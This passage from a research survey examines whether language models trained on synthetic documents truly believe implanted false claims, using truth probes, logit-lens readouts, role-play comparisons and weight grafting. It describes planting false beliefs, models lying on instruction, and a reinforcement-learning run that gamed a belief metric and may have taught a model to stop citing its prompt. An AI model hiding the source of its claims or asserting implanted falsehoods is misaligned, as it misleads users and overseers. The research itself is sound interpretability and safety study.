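The cleanest readings come from the few tokens between the end of the tag and the start of the user's message. At that point the model has read the whole claim but has not yet received a question, and every model is processing the same text.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Single-claim SDF | The false claim it trained on | 0.006 |
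| Single-claim SDF | False claims that other models trained on | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | False, not in its training data | 0.013 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |

In the original model, the readout distinguishes false claims from true ones. About one falsity word appears for every two lists when the claim is false, and about one for every 140 when it is true. In a single-claim model, the implanted claim looks like a true one. A false claim also looks true in the tag-trained model, even though that model was never trained on documents about it.

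Sutradhar and Roger also averaged the readout over the words of the models' answers and found a similar pattern. That comparison is less direct because the original model won't assert most of these claims as its own, so the researchers ran it on answers that the tag-trained model had written. Some of the doubt they measured in the original model could be a reaction to text it hadn't written.

The standard probe used by Slocum and colleagues classified prompted claims as true. Here, a claim in the prompt produces clear signs of doubt, as in the original model's high readout, unless the model has been trained to accept it. But their prompts were long and persuasive, whereas the tag holds a single bare sentence. Running the lens on their prompts would show whether it can distinguish a model that was only prompted with a claim from one trained to accept it, or whether a persuasive enough prompt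 also lowers the readout.

A lens fitted to the original model might also miss doubt in a fine-tuned one. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the averaged Jacobian is specific to one version of a model, and fine-tuning could move doubt to a new direction in the activations. Sutradhar and Roger therefore fitted a new lens to each trained model, but the readouts for false and true claims in the tag still differed by at most 0.004.

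The two lenses can detect different kinds of hidden doubt. The old lens uses the original model's later layers, so it would show doubt that remained in the trained model's middle layers even if the trained model's later layers had learned to block it. A refitted lens should show doubt that has moved to a new direction but that the model could still put into words. Both readings are close to zero, which is evidence against the version of the assertion reflex in which the model represents "false" in its middle layers and suppresses the word just before output.

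They don't rule out an assertion reflex that works earlier in the network. After generating the training documents, the researchers had a language model remove all hedging and any allusion to the true version of the claim. A model trained on such documents learns that words like "false" do not follow a tagged claim. The lens measures what a model is disposed to say, so learning this could by itself lower the readout, even if the model kept its old knowledge in a form it wasn't disposed to voice. The adversarial probes that picked out most implanted falsehoods in Llama 3.1 8B may have relied on something like this.

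### Why other models' claims raise less doubt

The 0.324 reading serves as a control. If SDF had affected only the implanted claim, the readout for other false claims should have stayed near 0.534.

For the claim a model was trained on, the readout drops from 0.534 to 0.006, a fall of 0.528. For claims the model never trained on, it drops by 0.210. About 40% of the fall for the trained claim would then come from a general effect of fine-tuning, and the other 60% from training on the claim itself.

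The split is rough, partly because the two averages may cover different claims. The researchers used 80 claims for their main lens readings, but there are only 25 single-claim models. The original model's readout also varies with the kind of claim, and its average would probably be lower in a sample with more events from after its training cutoff.

If the drop is real, fine-tuning may have made the models more credulous. The single-claim models all trained on confident accounts of something false, and the same generator produced the claims, so the models might have become more likely to accept another claim of that kind. They may also be as sceptical as before but less likely to comment. Gurnee and colleagues compared a chat model with its version from before chat training. Only the chat model's activations contained an assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, while it was still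 reading the user's message. A word like "wrong" at the end of a tag is the same type of reaction, and training on thousands of plain documents could make such reactions less common.

Other chat behaviour does deteriorate in this way. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe models that seem to lose the ability to end a reply after SDF. The reply starts normally, then trails off into random tokens or text that resembles a web document. This happened in 2% to 10% of replies from one 120-billion-parameter model and almost never in another.

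### Telling real things from invented ones

More credulous models should also accept other falsehoods, including ones that nobody put in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with a method from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They ask the model whether something is real or fictional, write the words "It is" as the start of its answer, and look at the probabilities of the next word:

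p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

They average p over three wordings and three system prompts. The test pairs each of 24 invented things that appear nowhere in the training data with a real thing of the same type. For example, it pairs the invented mineral orrenite with olivine and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The separation is the mean p for the real things minus the mean p for the invented ones. A separation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that p doesn't distinguish the two groups.

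| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Single-claim SDF (mean of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Tag-trained | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The whole loss comes from the invented things. After SDF on one claim, the models still classify olivine as real, but the average probability that orrenite and the other invented things are real rises from under 1% to about 34%. Separation fell less, from 0.992 to 0.925, on a second set that used famous fiction such as Hogwarts and the Death Star, presumably because the training data contains a lot of text that identifies Hogwarts as fiction and nothing about orrenite.

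Synthetic documents present many invented people, companies and studies as real. Training on them may teach a model that an unfamiliar name usually belongs to something that exists. This would be an unintended change in the model's beliefs about the world, logically unrelated to the implanted claim.

Nutter and colleagues call this loss *reality drift* and found it in larger models. When they implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B, separation on invented things fell from 0.87 to 0.67. It fell further, to 0.31, in models they trained on documents describing an AI with a peculiar habit, such as promoting itself. These models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

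They also trained truth probes on unrelated statements and applied them to statements that something exists. In Qwen3-14B, the separation between real and invented things fell from 0.30 to 0.10, averaged over the models with peculiar habits, so the model also distinguishes them less well in its activations. Most of this drop came from the real things, which fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while the invented ones rose only from 0.45 to 0.50. In the model's answers, however, the invented ones rose a lot. The probe result looks more like a general blurring of true and false, which *what happens when you train models on false facts* also found in small Llama models, than a new belief in orrenite. Part of the change in the answers may be a stronger habit of writing "real".

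Reality drift is not an unavoidable price of implanting a claim. Nutter and colleagues tried running SDF on the version of the model from before its chat training and then adding the resulting change in weights to the chat model:

new weights = chat weights + (base weights after SDF − base weights).

With this method, which they call grafting, the model asserted the five false claims at a rate of 82%, against 93% for ordinary SDF, and its separation was 0.81. They also stopped ordinary SDF early, when the model asserted the claims about as often as the grafted one, and that model's separation was only 0.60. Two models can therefore assert an implanted claim about equally often and differ greatly in how much else has changed. The comparison also suggests that the damage comes largely from running document training on top of chat training, and less from the content of the false claims.

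The tag may protect a model in a similar way. In one experiment, Nutter and colleagues put a fixed marker in front of each training document without training the model to produce the marker. In ordinary SDF, this lowered the average probability that invented things were real from 59% to 28%, but the model also showed the intended behaviour less. Every document the tag-trained model learned from followed a tag, so the model could tie what it learned to the tag and change its behaviour less elsewhere.

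### False statements outside the tag

However, doubt did not persist in every case outside the tag. Sutradhar and Roger put the false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data in the system prompt, either inside the tag or without it.

| Model | Inside the tag | In the system prompt without a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Tag-trained, before and after reinforcement learning | 0.00–0.01 | 0.31–0.34 |

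The original model's readouts are about three times as high for statements like "The city of Baghdad is in China" as for the researchers' own false claims. This is expected, because the Baghdad statement contradicts a fact that any model has learned, while many of the researchers' claims concern obscure details or recent events.

In the trained models, the readout without a tag fell by more than 80%. If the tag switched belief on, the readout should have stayed near 1.74 whenever the tag was absent. Most of the drop in the first column must therefore have a cause that doesn't depend on the tag. Refitted lenses gave much the same result, so a mismatch between the old lens and the new model doesn't explain the drop.

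The real-or-fictional test suggests that the tag-trained model did not become credulous in general, since it stayed closer to the original on that test than the single-claim models did. Its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning also remained within the margin of error, which would be odd if it now accepted that Baghdad is in China. The model may instead have learned to take anything in the system prompt as given, because the tag had always been there during training. Marks and Tegmark's statements were also in the system prompt, whereas the real-or-fictional question comes with an ordinary system prompt that makes no claim about the thing in question.

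The near-zero values inside the tag therefore may not reflect a change in belief. A model that has learned not to dispute its system prompt would show few words of doubt about a false claim there, whether or not its beliefs had changed. A simple test would be to put the same statements in the user's message and ask the model whether they are true. If it still rejected them, and the readout rose again, the training would have changed how the model treats the system prompt more than what it believes.

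### Whether the readout predicts persistence

If a low falsity readout means a model holds a claim the way it holds ordinary knowledge, the model should defend the claim when a user disputes it. Sutradhar and Roger tested this on the 80 claims from their lens readings, with four conversations per claim. In each, the user first asks whether the claim is accurate, then says it contradicts reliable sources, and finally says authoritative references state the opposite and tells the model to correct itself. The model counts as holding the claim if it asserts it at the start and after both rebuttals.

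| Model | Conversations in which it held the claim | Correlation between readout and holding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | Too few held to calculate |
| Tag-trained | 47% | +0.03 (−0.20 to +0.26) |
| After reinforcement learning | 55% | −0.37 (−0.53 to −0.16) |

Models with lower readouts held their claims more often. The original model has a high readout and held a claim in only about two of its 320 conversations, while the trained models have low readouts and did so about half the time. This is weak evidence of a causal link between readout and persistence, because there are so few models and because the training was designed to change the behaviour and could have lowered the readout as a side effect.

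Comparisons between claims within one model are more informative. The tag-trained model gave up claims roughly half the time, but the readout didn't predict which ones, since the claims it gave up had no more falsity words than those it kept. After reinforcement learning, the model tended to give up the claims with higher readouts. A claim that this model never held has a higher readout than one it did hold 79% of the time, compared with 47% for the tag-trained model, where 50% is chance.

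The link may be weak partly because almost all the readouts are close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Another possible reason is that a model can give up a claim without having represented it as false. For example, claims about events after the training cutoff are among those that the tag-trained model defends least well. It has learned nothing that contradicts them, so we would expect few falsity words, but its only evidence for them is a sentence in its prompt. With such weak evidence, it is sensible for the model to yield when the user cites authoritative references.

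Small chat models also sometimes abandon correct answers when a user keeps disagreeing. A useful baseline would be how often the same model keeps a *true* claim through these two rebuttals. If that rate were 95%, the 47% rate for false claims would show that the readout misses an important difference between implanted claims and knowledge, but if it were only 60%, the difference would be modest.

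Single-claim SDF models resisted rebuttals better than either version of the tag-trained model, although all three have readouts near zero. So the readout can flag a claim that a model plainly rejects, but when it is near zero, it can't rank claims by how firmly the model holds them.

### The effects of reinforcement learning and model size

The negative correlation after reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because the reward penalized any answer that rejected the claim or attributed it to the prompt, even in the written reasoning. The reward never used the lens, but the penalty makes the model less disposed to write such things, and the lens measures what a model is disposed to write. The rise in persistence from 47% to 55% has a similar problem, because the reward and the persistence test both count how often a model sticks to the claim.

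Models trained this way can find shortcuts. In one failed training run with a higher learning rate, the model scored perfectly on the researchers' main measure of belief because its reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing, leaving it nowhere to cite the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger warn that their reward may have taught the final model to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the claim. However, the reward alone can't explain the low falsity readouts, since the tag-trained model already had them before reinforcement learning began.

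The lens readings may also not generalise to larger models, because they all come from a model with 8 billion parameters. Sutradhar and Roger trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on tagged claims and measured its behaviour. With 1,000 or more claims in its training data, it acted on new claims about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Since it usually cited the prompt, the larger model may have distinguished more clearly between its own knowledge and information from its prompt. If so, its middle layers could contain more words of doubt than the smaller model's.

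## Models that assert falsehoods while playing a role

A language model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Outside the role, the same model will explain that physicists abandoned the aether long ago. Role-play is a useful comparison for implanted claims because it shows that a model can assert a falsehood fluently while keeping the knowledge that contradicts it. Role-play also suggests another version of the assertion reflex, in which fine-tuning leaves the model permanently playing someone who thinks cakes should be baked at 450°F. The feature for hypothetical scenarios in the adversarial probe was a possible sign of something similar.

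### Historical characters and their mistaken beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) created 15 characters for *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* Ten were real people, including Darwin, Thucydides, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected ("era-false"). Since both sets are false, a difference between their probe readings should reflect the character's views.

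The researchers gave these characters to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, which hint at the character without naming them
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains the model to prefer replies in character over its usual ones, and then trains it on descriptions of itself as the character

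Most of these methods produced convincing characters. When asked for personal details such as its name and birthplace, Llama answered as the character every time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 50% of the time with 32 biographical examples.

All 15 characters in the fine-tuning data answered the same 300 questions, such as what smell takes them back somewhere. These answers teach the model an identity and a manner of speaking, but it mostly has to infer what the character would think about light. The synthetic documents used in SDF state the false claim outright, so we should expect character training to move truth readings less than SDF does, even if both can change what a model believes.

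### How far assertions and readings came apart

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a logistic truth probe on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They retrained the probe on the fine-tuned models' activations. The "lift" is the change in a falsehood's rescaled score after fine-tuning.

They also tested whether the models stood by the falsehoods. They wrote a false claim as the model's own first answer and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For comparison, they included models trained on bad medical advice that showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly in general. The table gives the results for Llama.

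| Training | Lift | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model's lift covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the model's other two figures cover 13 subject areas.

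After ordinary fine-tuning, the model almost always spoke as Darwin, but the reading for Darwin's mistakes moved only 5% of the way from false to true. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended claims that were true and accepted in the character's era 65% of the time, but defended falsehoods believed in that era only 14% of the time. They often withdrew a falsehood while staying in character, so breaking character doesn't fully explain the lower figure. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts, biographical examples and ordinary fine-tuning change what a model says but have little effect on how it represents truth.

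The final score for the era-believed falsehoods was 0.43, which implies they started at about 0.38. So the original model represented them as much less clearly false than statements like "The city of Baghdad is in China", perhaps because it had read many old texts that assert them. Without the starting value, a researcher could easily mistake 0.43 for a half-implanted belief.

When the models played a role, scores fell less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones with all four methods. At layer 56 of 80, this difference was 0.86 for the system prompt and 0.93 for ordinary fine-tuning, on the probe's raw scale, and it had the same sign for all 15 characters. However, the era-believed statements still scored on the false side.

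In Llama, the effect also doesn't depend entirely on the examples describing the right character. With 32 examples from the matching biography, the difference at layer 30 was 0.88. It fell to 0.67 when the examples came from a mixture of other characters, and to about 0.35 when they were encyclopedia facts about subjects like Antarctica. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a clear difference.

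These layer-30 figures deserve less weight than the others. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text and applied it to chats. In a transfer test on Llama, the probe reliably ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56 (AUC 0.92) but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. They also warn that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. They placed each statement in the user's message, so the readings show how a model in character processes someone else's claim. They report that the results changed little when they scored the statements as the model's own replies, as Slocum and colleagues had done.

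A separate probe, trained to distinguish statements that people of an era would have believed from those they would have considered false, was 95% accurate. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model therefore stores information about what people of a period would have accepted separately from information about what is true. It needs both kinds of information to play Darwin without adopting his beliefs about physics.

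### Deeper character training

Open Character Training changed the readings for the era's mistakes, and in Llama it also lowered the readings for modern truths that people of the character's time rejected. The trained Llama models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. This pattern would be expected if the training had changed the model's world model. The researchers describe it as a partial shift from role-play to an internalised worldview.

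The size of the shift is hard to measure because the training also rotated the truth direction. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.40 at layer 56, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. The table below shows how far the era-believed statements rose relative to the era-false ones at that layer under each scoring method.

| Probe direction | Where the 0 and 1 points come from | Relative rise |
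|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Trained model | 0.20 |
| Original | Original model | 0.04 |
| Original | Trained model | 0.39 |

All three figures are positive, but the largest is almost ten times the smallest. The lower readings for modern truths appeared only with the retrained probe. The +0.12 for Open Character Training in the earlier table is also a relative rise, this time at layer 30, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other lifts.

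The probe readings are a poor guide to how firmly the models defended their claims. In a control experiment, the researchers gave Llama ordinary fine-tuning on about 7,000 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace. The lift in the probe readings was 0.17, but the model defended only 3% of the claims when challenged. Open Character Training changed the readings by a similar amount, but those models defended 62% of the claims. Some of that persistence may reflect a general tendency to defend whatever they have said, since these models also defended 13.5% of the era-false claims, which the character would have rejected, compared with 0.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The misaligned models defended even harmless factual errors at high rates.

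### Readings that reverse during a conversation

The historical characters barely moved the truth readings, but other kinds of role-play can reverse them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", wrote each possible answer as the model's reply, and saved the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and summarised its scores for a set of questions as

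margin = sum over questions of [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)].

For example, if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation reverses the two scores, the question adds −5. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's margin on ordinary science questions became negative. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers also reversed, and both effects appeared in Qwen3 14B as well. The probe may have been detecting which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a stricter probe on data that included opposite-day examples, labelled by whether the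 answers were actually true.

They used the stricter probe on two conversations that Gemma had not written, replaying them as if it had. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both cases, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The researchers show the size of these reversals only in plots, but they tabulate the accuracy of the model's answers.

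| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The consciousness questions are the weaker test because scoring them requires deciding whether the model has experiences. The chakras questions were meant to be less ambiguous, and on those the model went from answering mostly correctly to getting none right.

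The researchers varied the conversations to find out what caused the reversals. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one, so it didn't matter whether the model had produced the words itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings, and a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one under test changed them only a little more.

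The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the user reveals that this was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin moved back substantially towards the correct answers but remained below zero.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. The scripted argument is the best evidence for this, since it would be strange for a model to change its mind about its own consciousness every time the speaker changes. The effect was somewhat smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one, so it isn't a sign of a weak model. However, the researchers tested only a few conversations. They also read the activations after an answer was in place, so they could not show that these representations cause the model's answers.

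Another experiment suggests that a direction's meaning can depend on the conversation. The researchers found a direction that predicted, just before the model answered, whether the right answer was "yes", and added it to the activations. This pushed the model towards answering "yes" to the chakras questions when there was no earlier conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. The effect did not reverse for the consciousness questions.

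A truth reading may therefore reflect the current conversation rather than a lasting belief. Someone who probed Gemma only at the end of the chakras conversation might conclude that it had acquired new spiritual beliefs, even though its weights had not changed and the original readings would return in a new conversation.

Role-play is less likely to affect probe readings from SDF models, because researchers usually take them from short questions with no earlier conversation. If the probe classifies the implanted 450°F claim as true in that setting, the cause must be in the weights. But a permanently adopted role would also be stored in the weights, so the reading doesn't rule out such a role.

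### Why some roles move the readings and others do not

The results most likely differ because the false claims in the Gemma experiments are asserted in the model's own voice, whereas nobody tells the model playing Darwin that the aether exists. Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts also stated the false claims outright, and probes classified those claims as true. How obvious the pretence is may also matter. The prompt "You are Charles Darwin" makes it obvious, as does a request for a story, while in the chakras conversation the model drifts into its role. The researchers also used different probes and took readings at different points in the chat. Repeating the measurement after the model has argued for the aether as Darwin over several turns would help to separate these explanations.

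The effect of lying on a model's truth direction can also depend on the layer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, told Llama 3.1 8B either to answer honestly or to lie about simple facts, and calculated a truth direction for each condition at every layer. The two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers. The direction for lying began to turn away in the middle layers and pointed almost the opposite way in the later ones. The researchers interpret this as the model first retrieving the correct answer and then transforming it to follow the instruction.

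The same rotation appeared when the model described an object's position from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to deception. Yang and colleagues also copied the activity of a few attention heads, which carry information between tokens, from the lying runs into the honest ones. This reproduced much of the lying behaviour and rotated the truth direction, so the behaviour and the rotation seem to have a common cause.

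In Gemma, by contrast, the readings were reversed from the first layers where the probe worked, about a third of the way through the network. The true answer may therefore stay readable in earlier layers when a model is told to lie but not when it plays a conversational role, though the two studies used different models and prompts. If an SDF model were playing a role the way Llama lies on request, the implanted claim would read as false in some middle layers and as true in later ones. The main SDF probe results come from a single layer, so they can't show whether this happens.

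### Pretending when a false answer would do harm

A model that is only pretending should stop when it has a good enough reason to tell the truth. Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting a false claim in the original model's system prompt and instructing the model to pretend to believe it. On their ordinary tests, the pretending model often sided with the false claim, so its answers alone would not have revealed that it was pretending.

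Slocum and colleagues then created scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm, so the instruction to pretend conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. The pretending model stopped asserting subtle technical falsehoods and false events dated before its training cutoff much more often than the SDF models did. They chart this result without giving exact percentages.

In these two categories, the SDF models clearly behave differently from a model that is playing a role. It makes sense that the contrast appeared there, because the two would be harder to tell apart on egregious falsehoods or events after the training cutoff. SDF models often abandon egregious falsehoods too, and a role-playing model has no correct answer to return to for most events after its cutoff.

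The comparison is weaker evidence about models that don't recognise they are playing a role. An SDF model has no role-play instruction to set aside, so it might keep giving the false answer even if it still had its older knowledge.

### Telling an implanted belief from a permanent role

In practice, a role depends on who is speaking and what the conversation has established, so changing either should reveal whether a model is playing one. A permanent role that nothing could interrupt would be very hard to distinguish from a belief. The table shows what we would expect from a model trained on the cake documents.

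| Condition | Implanted belief | Permanently adopted role |
|---|---|---|
| A long conversation about something else comes first | 450°F still reads as true | 450°F may go back to reading as false |
| The model plays a baker who uses 350°F | The model says 350°F, but 350°F reads as false | The model says 350°F, and 350°F reads as true |
| A wrong temperature would cause harm | The model still says 450°F, which reads as true | The model says 350°F, or says 450°F while 450°F reads as false |

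The baker test reverses the experiment with the historical characters. If the model takes 450°F to be correct, it should now treat the old temperature as it treated the aether when playing Darwin. It could state the old temperature in character, but would represent it as false and withdraw it when challenged. If 450°F was only part of a role, giving the model a different role should bring back the older knowledge.

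The results for Gemma show why each of these tests also needs a comparison with ordinary knowledge. A conversation can reverse the readings even for things a model learned in its original training, so a reversal for the cake claim wouldn't by itself show that the claim was part of a role. Researchers would need to test a genuine fact of similar plausibility in the same conversation and check whether the reading for the implanted claim changed more.

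Slocum and colleagues have tried parts of this on SDF models. They surrounded their questions with up to ten unrelated but provocative remarks, and the models' answers agreed with the implanted claims as often as before. The researchers take this as evidence against a "trigger reflex" that only direct questions set off. This test examined the models' answers but not their activations. The researchers did probe activations under two other changes of context, a switch from multiple-choice questions to chats and a warning that the model had been fine-tuned on something false, but neither involved a long conversation about another subject.

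In another experiment, they gave SDF models a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, and the models gave up their implanted claims much more often. But when the search returned the false account to the original model, it abandoned its genuine knowledge to a similar extent for most kinds of claim. Without this comparison with ordinary knowledge, the first result would have looked like evidence that the implanted claims were unusually shallow.

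Slocum and colleagues used the harm scenarios to test how high stakes affect the models' answers, but they do not report truth readings from those scenarios. Such readings would help show whether an SDF model that gives a harmful false answer also represents it as true. Nobody appears to have tried the persona test on an SDF model, although it would need little more than a system prompt and existing probes.

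## Where in the network a fine-tuned fact is recalled

A truth probe can detect information about a claim in an activation, but it can't show which part of the network put it there. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network, and a model may need only some of those changes to recall a new fact. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed *dynamic weight grafting* to find out which ones. They introduced it in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, and a later version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. The method runs a pretrained model but switches to the fine-tuned model's weights for chosen words in a sentence. Nutter and colleagues also use the term "grafting", but they permanently add a complete set of weight changes to a model.

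### Why copying activations does not answer the question

Each layer of a language model adds something to the activation it receives. For one token,

h_next = h + f(h, W),

where h is the activation entering the layer, W is the layer's weights and f(h, W) is what the layer adds, partly by drawing on earlier tokens. The activation after layer 20 therefore contains the contributions of all 20 layers.

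Activation patching, which Marks and Tegmark used on their city statements, copies the activation h from one run into another. If a pretrained model gives the new answer after a researcher copies in the fine-tuned model's activation from after layer 20, layer 20 may have retrieved the fact, or layer 5 may have retrieved it and the next 15 layers passed it on. The copy also overwrites everything the pretrained model had computed at that point, some of which later layers may use.

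Grafting leaves h alone and changes only the weights:

h_next = h + f(h, W_fine-tuned).

A researcher can replace a layer's original weights with the fine-tuned ones, so that the layer adds what the fine-tuned layer would have added given the same input. If the new answer then appears, the fine-tuned weights at that point helped to produce it. The researcher can decide separately for each token and each component of the network whether to replace the weights.

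### One sentence, token by token

In *The Goal*, an invented film in the training data, the real actor Molly Hagan stars with Patrick Dempsey. After fine-tuning, a model should continue the prompt "Molly Hagan starred in a movie with" with "Patrick". The following procedure tests whether the fact is already present at Hagan's name.

1. Process "Molly Hagan" with the fine-tuned weights, and store the vectors that later tokens will draw on.
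2. Switch to the pretrained weights for "starred in a movie with".
3. Check whether "Patrick" is among the five most probable next tokens.

If it is, the fine-tuned weights must have added information about Dempsey to the activations at Hagan's name, and the pretrained model could extract it. This is the *enrichment route*.

The researcher tests the *recall route* by using the pretrained weights for every word before the last one, "with", and the fine-tuned weights only for "with". The activations at Hagan's name are then unaffected by fine-tuning, so the model has to retrieve the fact just before it answers.

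### How much each route restores

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL (1.5B). Their main dataset described 1,000 invented films with real actors, giving each film five short articles and five shorter texts, some in question-and-answer form. The table gives the results for prompts like the one about Hagan.

| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights | Correct name in the top five |
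|---|---|
| None | Near zero |
| First actor's name | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token | 53% in Gemma |
| First actor's name and last token | All or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, in all four models |
| Everything except those two | Near zero |
| All | 100% in Gemma |

In Gemma, the recall route was enough for about half the facts, and the rest also needed the fine-tuned weights at the actor's name. The recall route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia, while GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment route. In the older models, using fine-tuned weights everywhere except the name worked much better than using them only at the last token, so the words in between mattered too. The researchers suspect that the model can pick up the fact at these words and pass it on.

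Top-five accuracy is a lenient measure. The researchers chose it because a model may reasonably continue with "the" or a film title instead of a name. But in one Gemma example with only the last token grafted, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct name, "Uta", 0.8%, which counted as a success because "Uta" came fifth. The paper lists five randomly chosen examples of this kind. The correct name was in the top five in four of them but came first in only one. A single route is therefore often enough to put the correct name among the model's top five predictions, but not to make it the first.

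The word "with" might have mattered because it is also part of the phrase that expresses the relation between the actors. To test this, the researchers tried a question that ends "A: An actor named", and the last token mattered just as much.

They also found that recall happens late in the network, as well as late in the sentence. A model trained only on sentences that name actor A before actor B usually can't produce A when given B, a weakness known as the reversal curse. The researchers used this weakness to train one model that had learned the task's format but not the answers, and they trained another on both orders. They then moved parts of the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, they restored most of the performance by moving the feedforward networks, which process each token separately, and the matrix that writes attention's results into the activation,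 both from the last quarter of the layers.

The pattern also appeared with more natural text. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewrites of each article. The name and the last token together again restored nearly all the performance, though each was weaker alone.

### The case for reading belief from location

The two routes may correspond to the two explanations of implanted claims. If fine-tuning adds 450°F to the model's representation of cakes, its beliefs about cakes seem to have changed. The model may have learned only what to say after a cue if it retrieves 450°F just before answering.

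A network passes each token through its layers once, so a fact that is present early, at the entity's name, can feed into many later computations. A fact that appears in the last few layers can influence almost no further computation before the model outputs a word.

Mehri and Schütze (2026) provide some indirect support in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They distinguish "active" facts, which help a model learn other things, from "inert" facts, which it can only recall. To tell them apart, they took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned models on the labels for some places without revealing the rule. A model that learned "crab" for Paris should then give "crab" for Munich.

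This worked best for relations whose answers a linear probe could read at the subject's name before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation between probe accuracy and success was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. How well a model recalled the original facts was a weaker predictor. Information at the subject's name therefore seems to matter for using a fact as well as stating it. But this is only a correlation, and it concerns facts from pretraining. Mehri and Schütze did not test whether the models retrieved the inert facts late.

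*Physics of Language Models* (2023) gives an extreme example of an inert fact. A model trained on synthetic biographies predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy, yet after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost no questions about the other half. According to Mehri and Schütze, later results from this line of work show that fine-tuning can extract the knowledge linearly encoded at the entity.

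### Ordinary facts also come late

Late recall of a fine-tuned fact suggests an assertion reflex only if models recall ordinary knowledge differently. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-2 enriches its representation of the subject with related information, then uses attention to extract the answer from it. When the researchers replaced the enriched activations at the subject with ones from earlier layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Enrichment is therefore important for recalling pretrained facts, but much of the extraction still occurred without its later stages.

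Recall depth also varies between models. *ACE* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B recalls facts in deeper layers than the older GPT-J does, though not in the very last ones, so there is no fixed depth beyond which recall looks suspicious.

Gemma and Llama use their last layers to recall new facts about films, most of which contradict nothing the models had learned before. The late switch to false answers in *Layer of Truth* may therefore be typical of fine-tuned facts in general, which makes it less likely that the switch was a change to the Qwen model's output rather than its knowledge. Training the same Qwen model on new true facts and applying the same lens would show whether the late switch depends on the facts being false.

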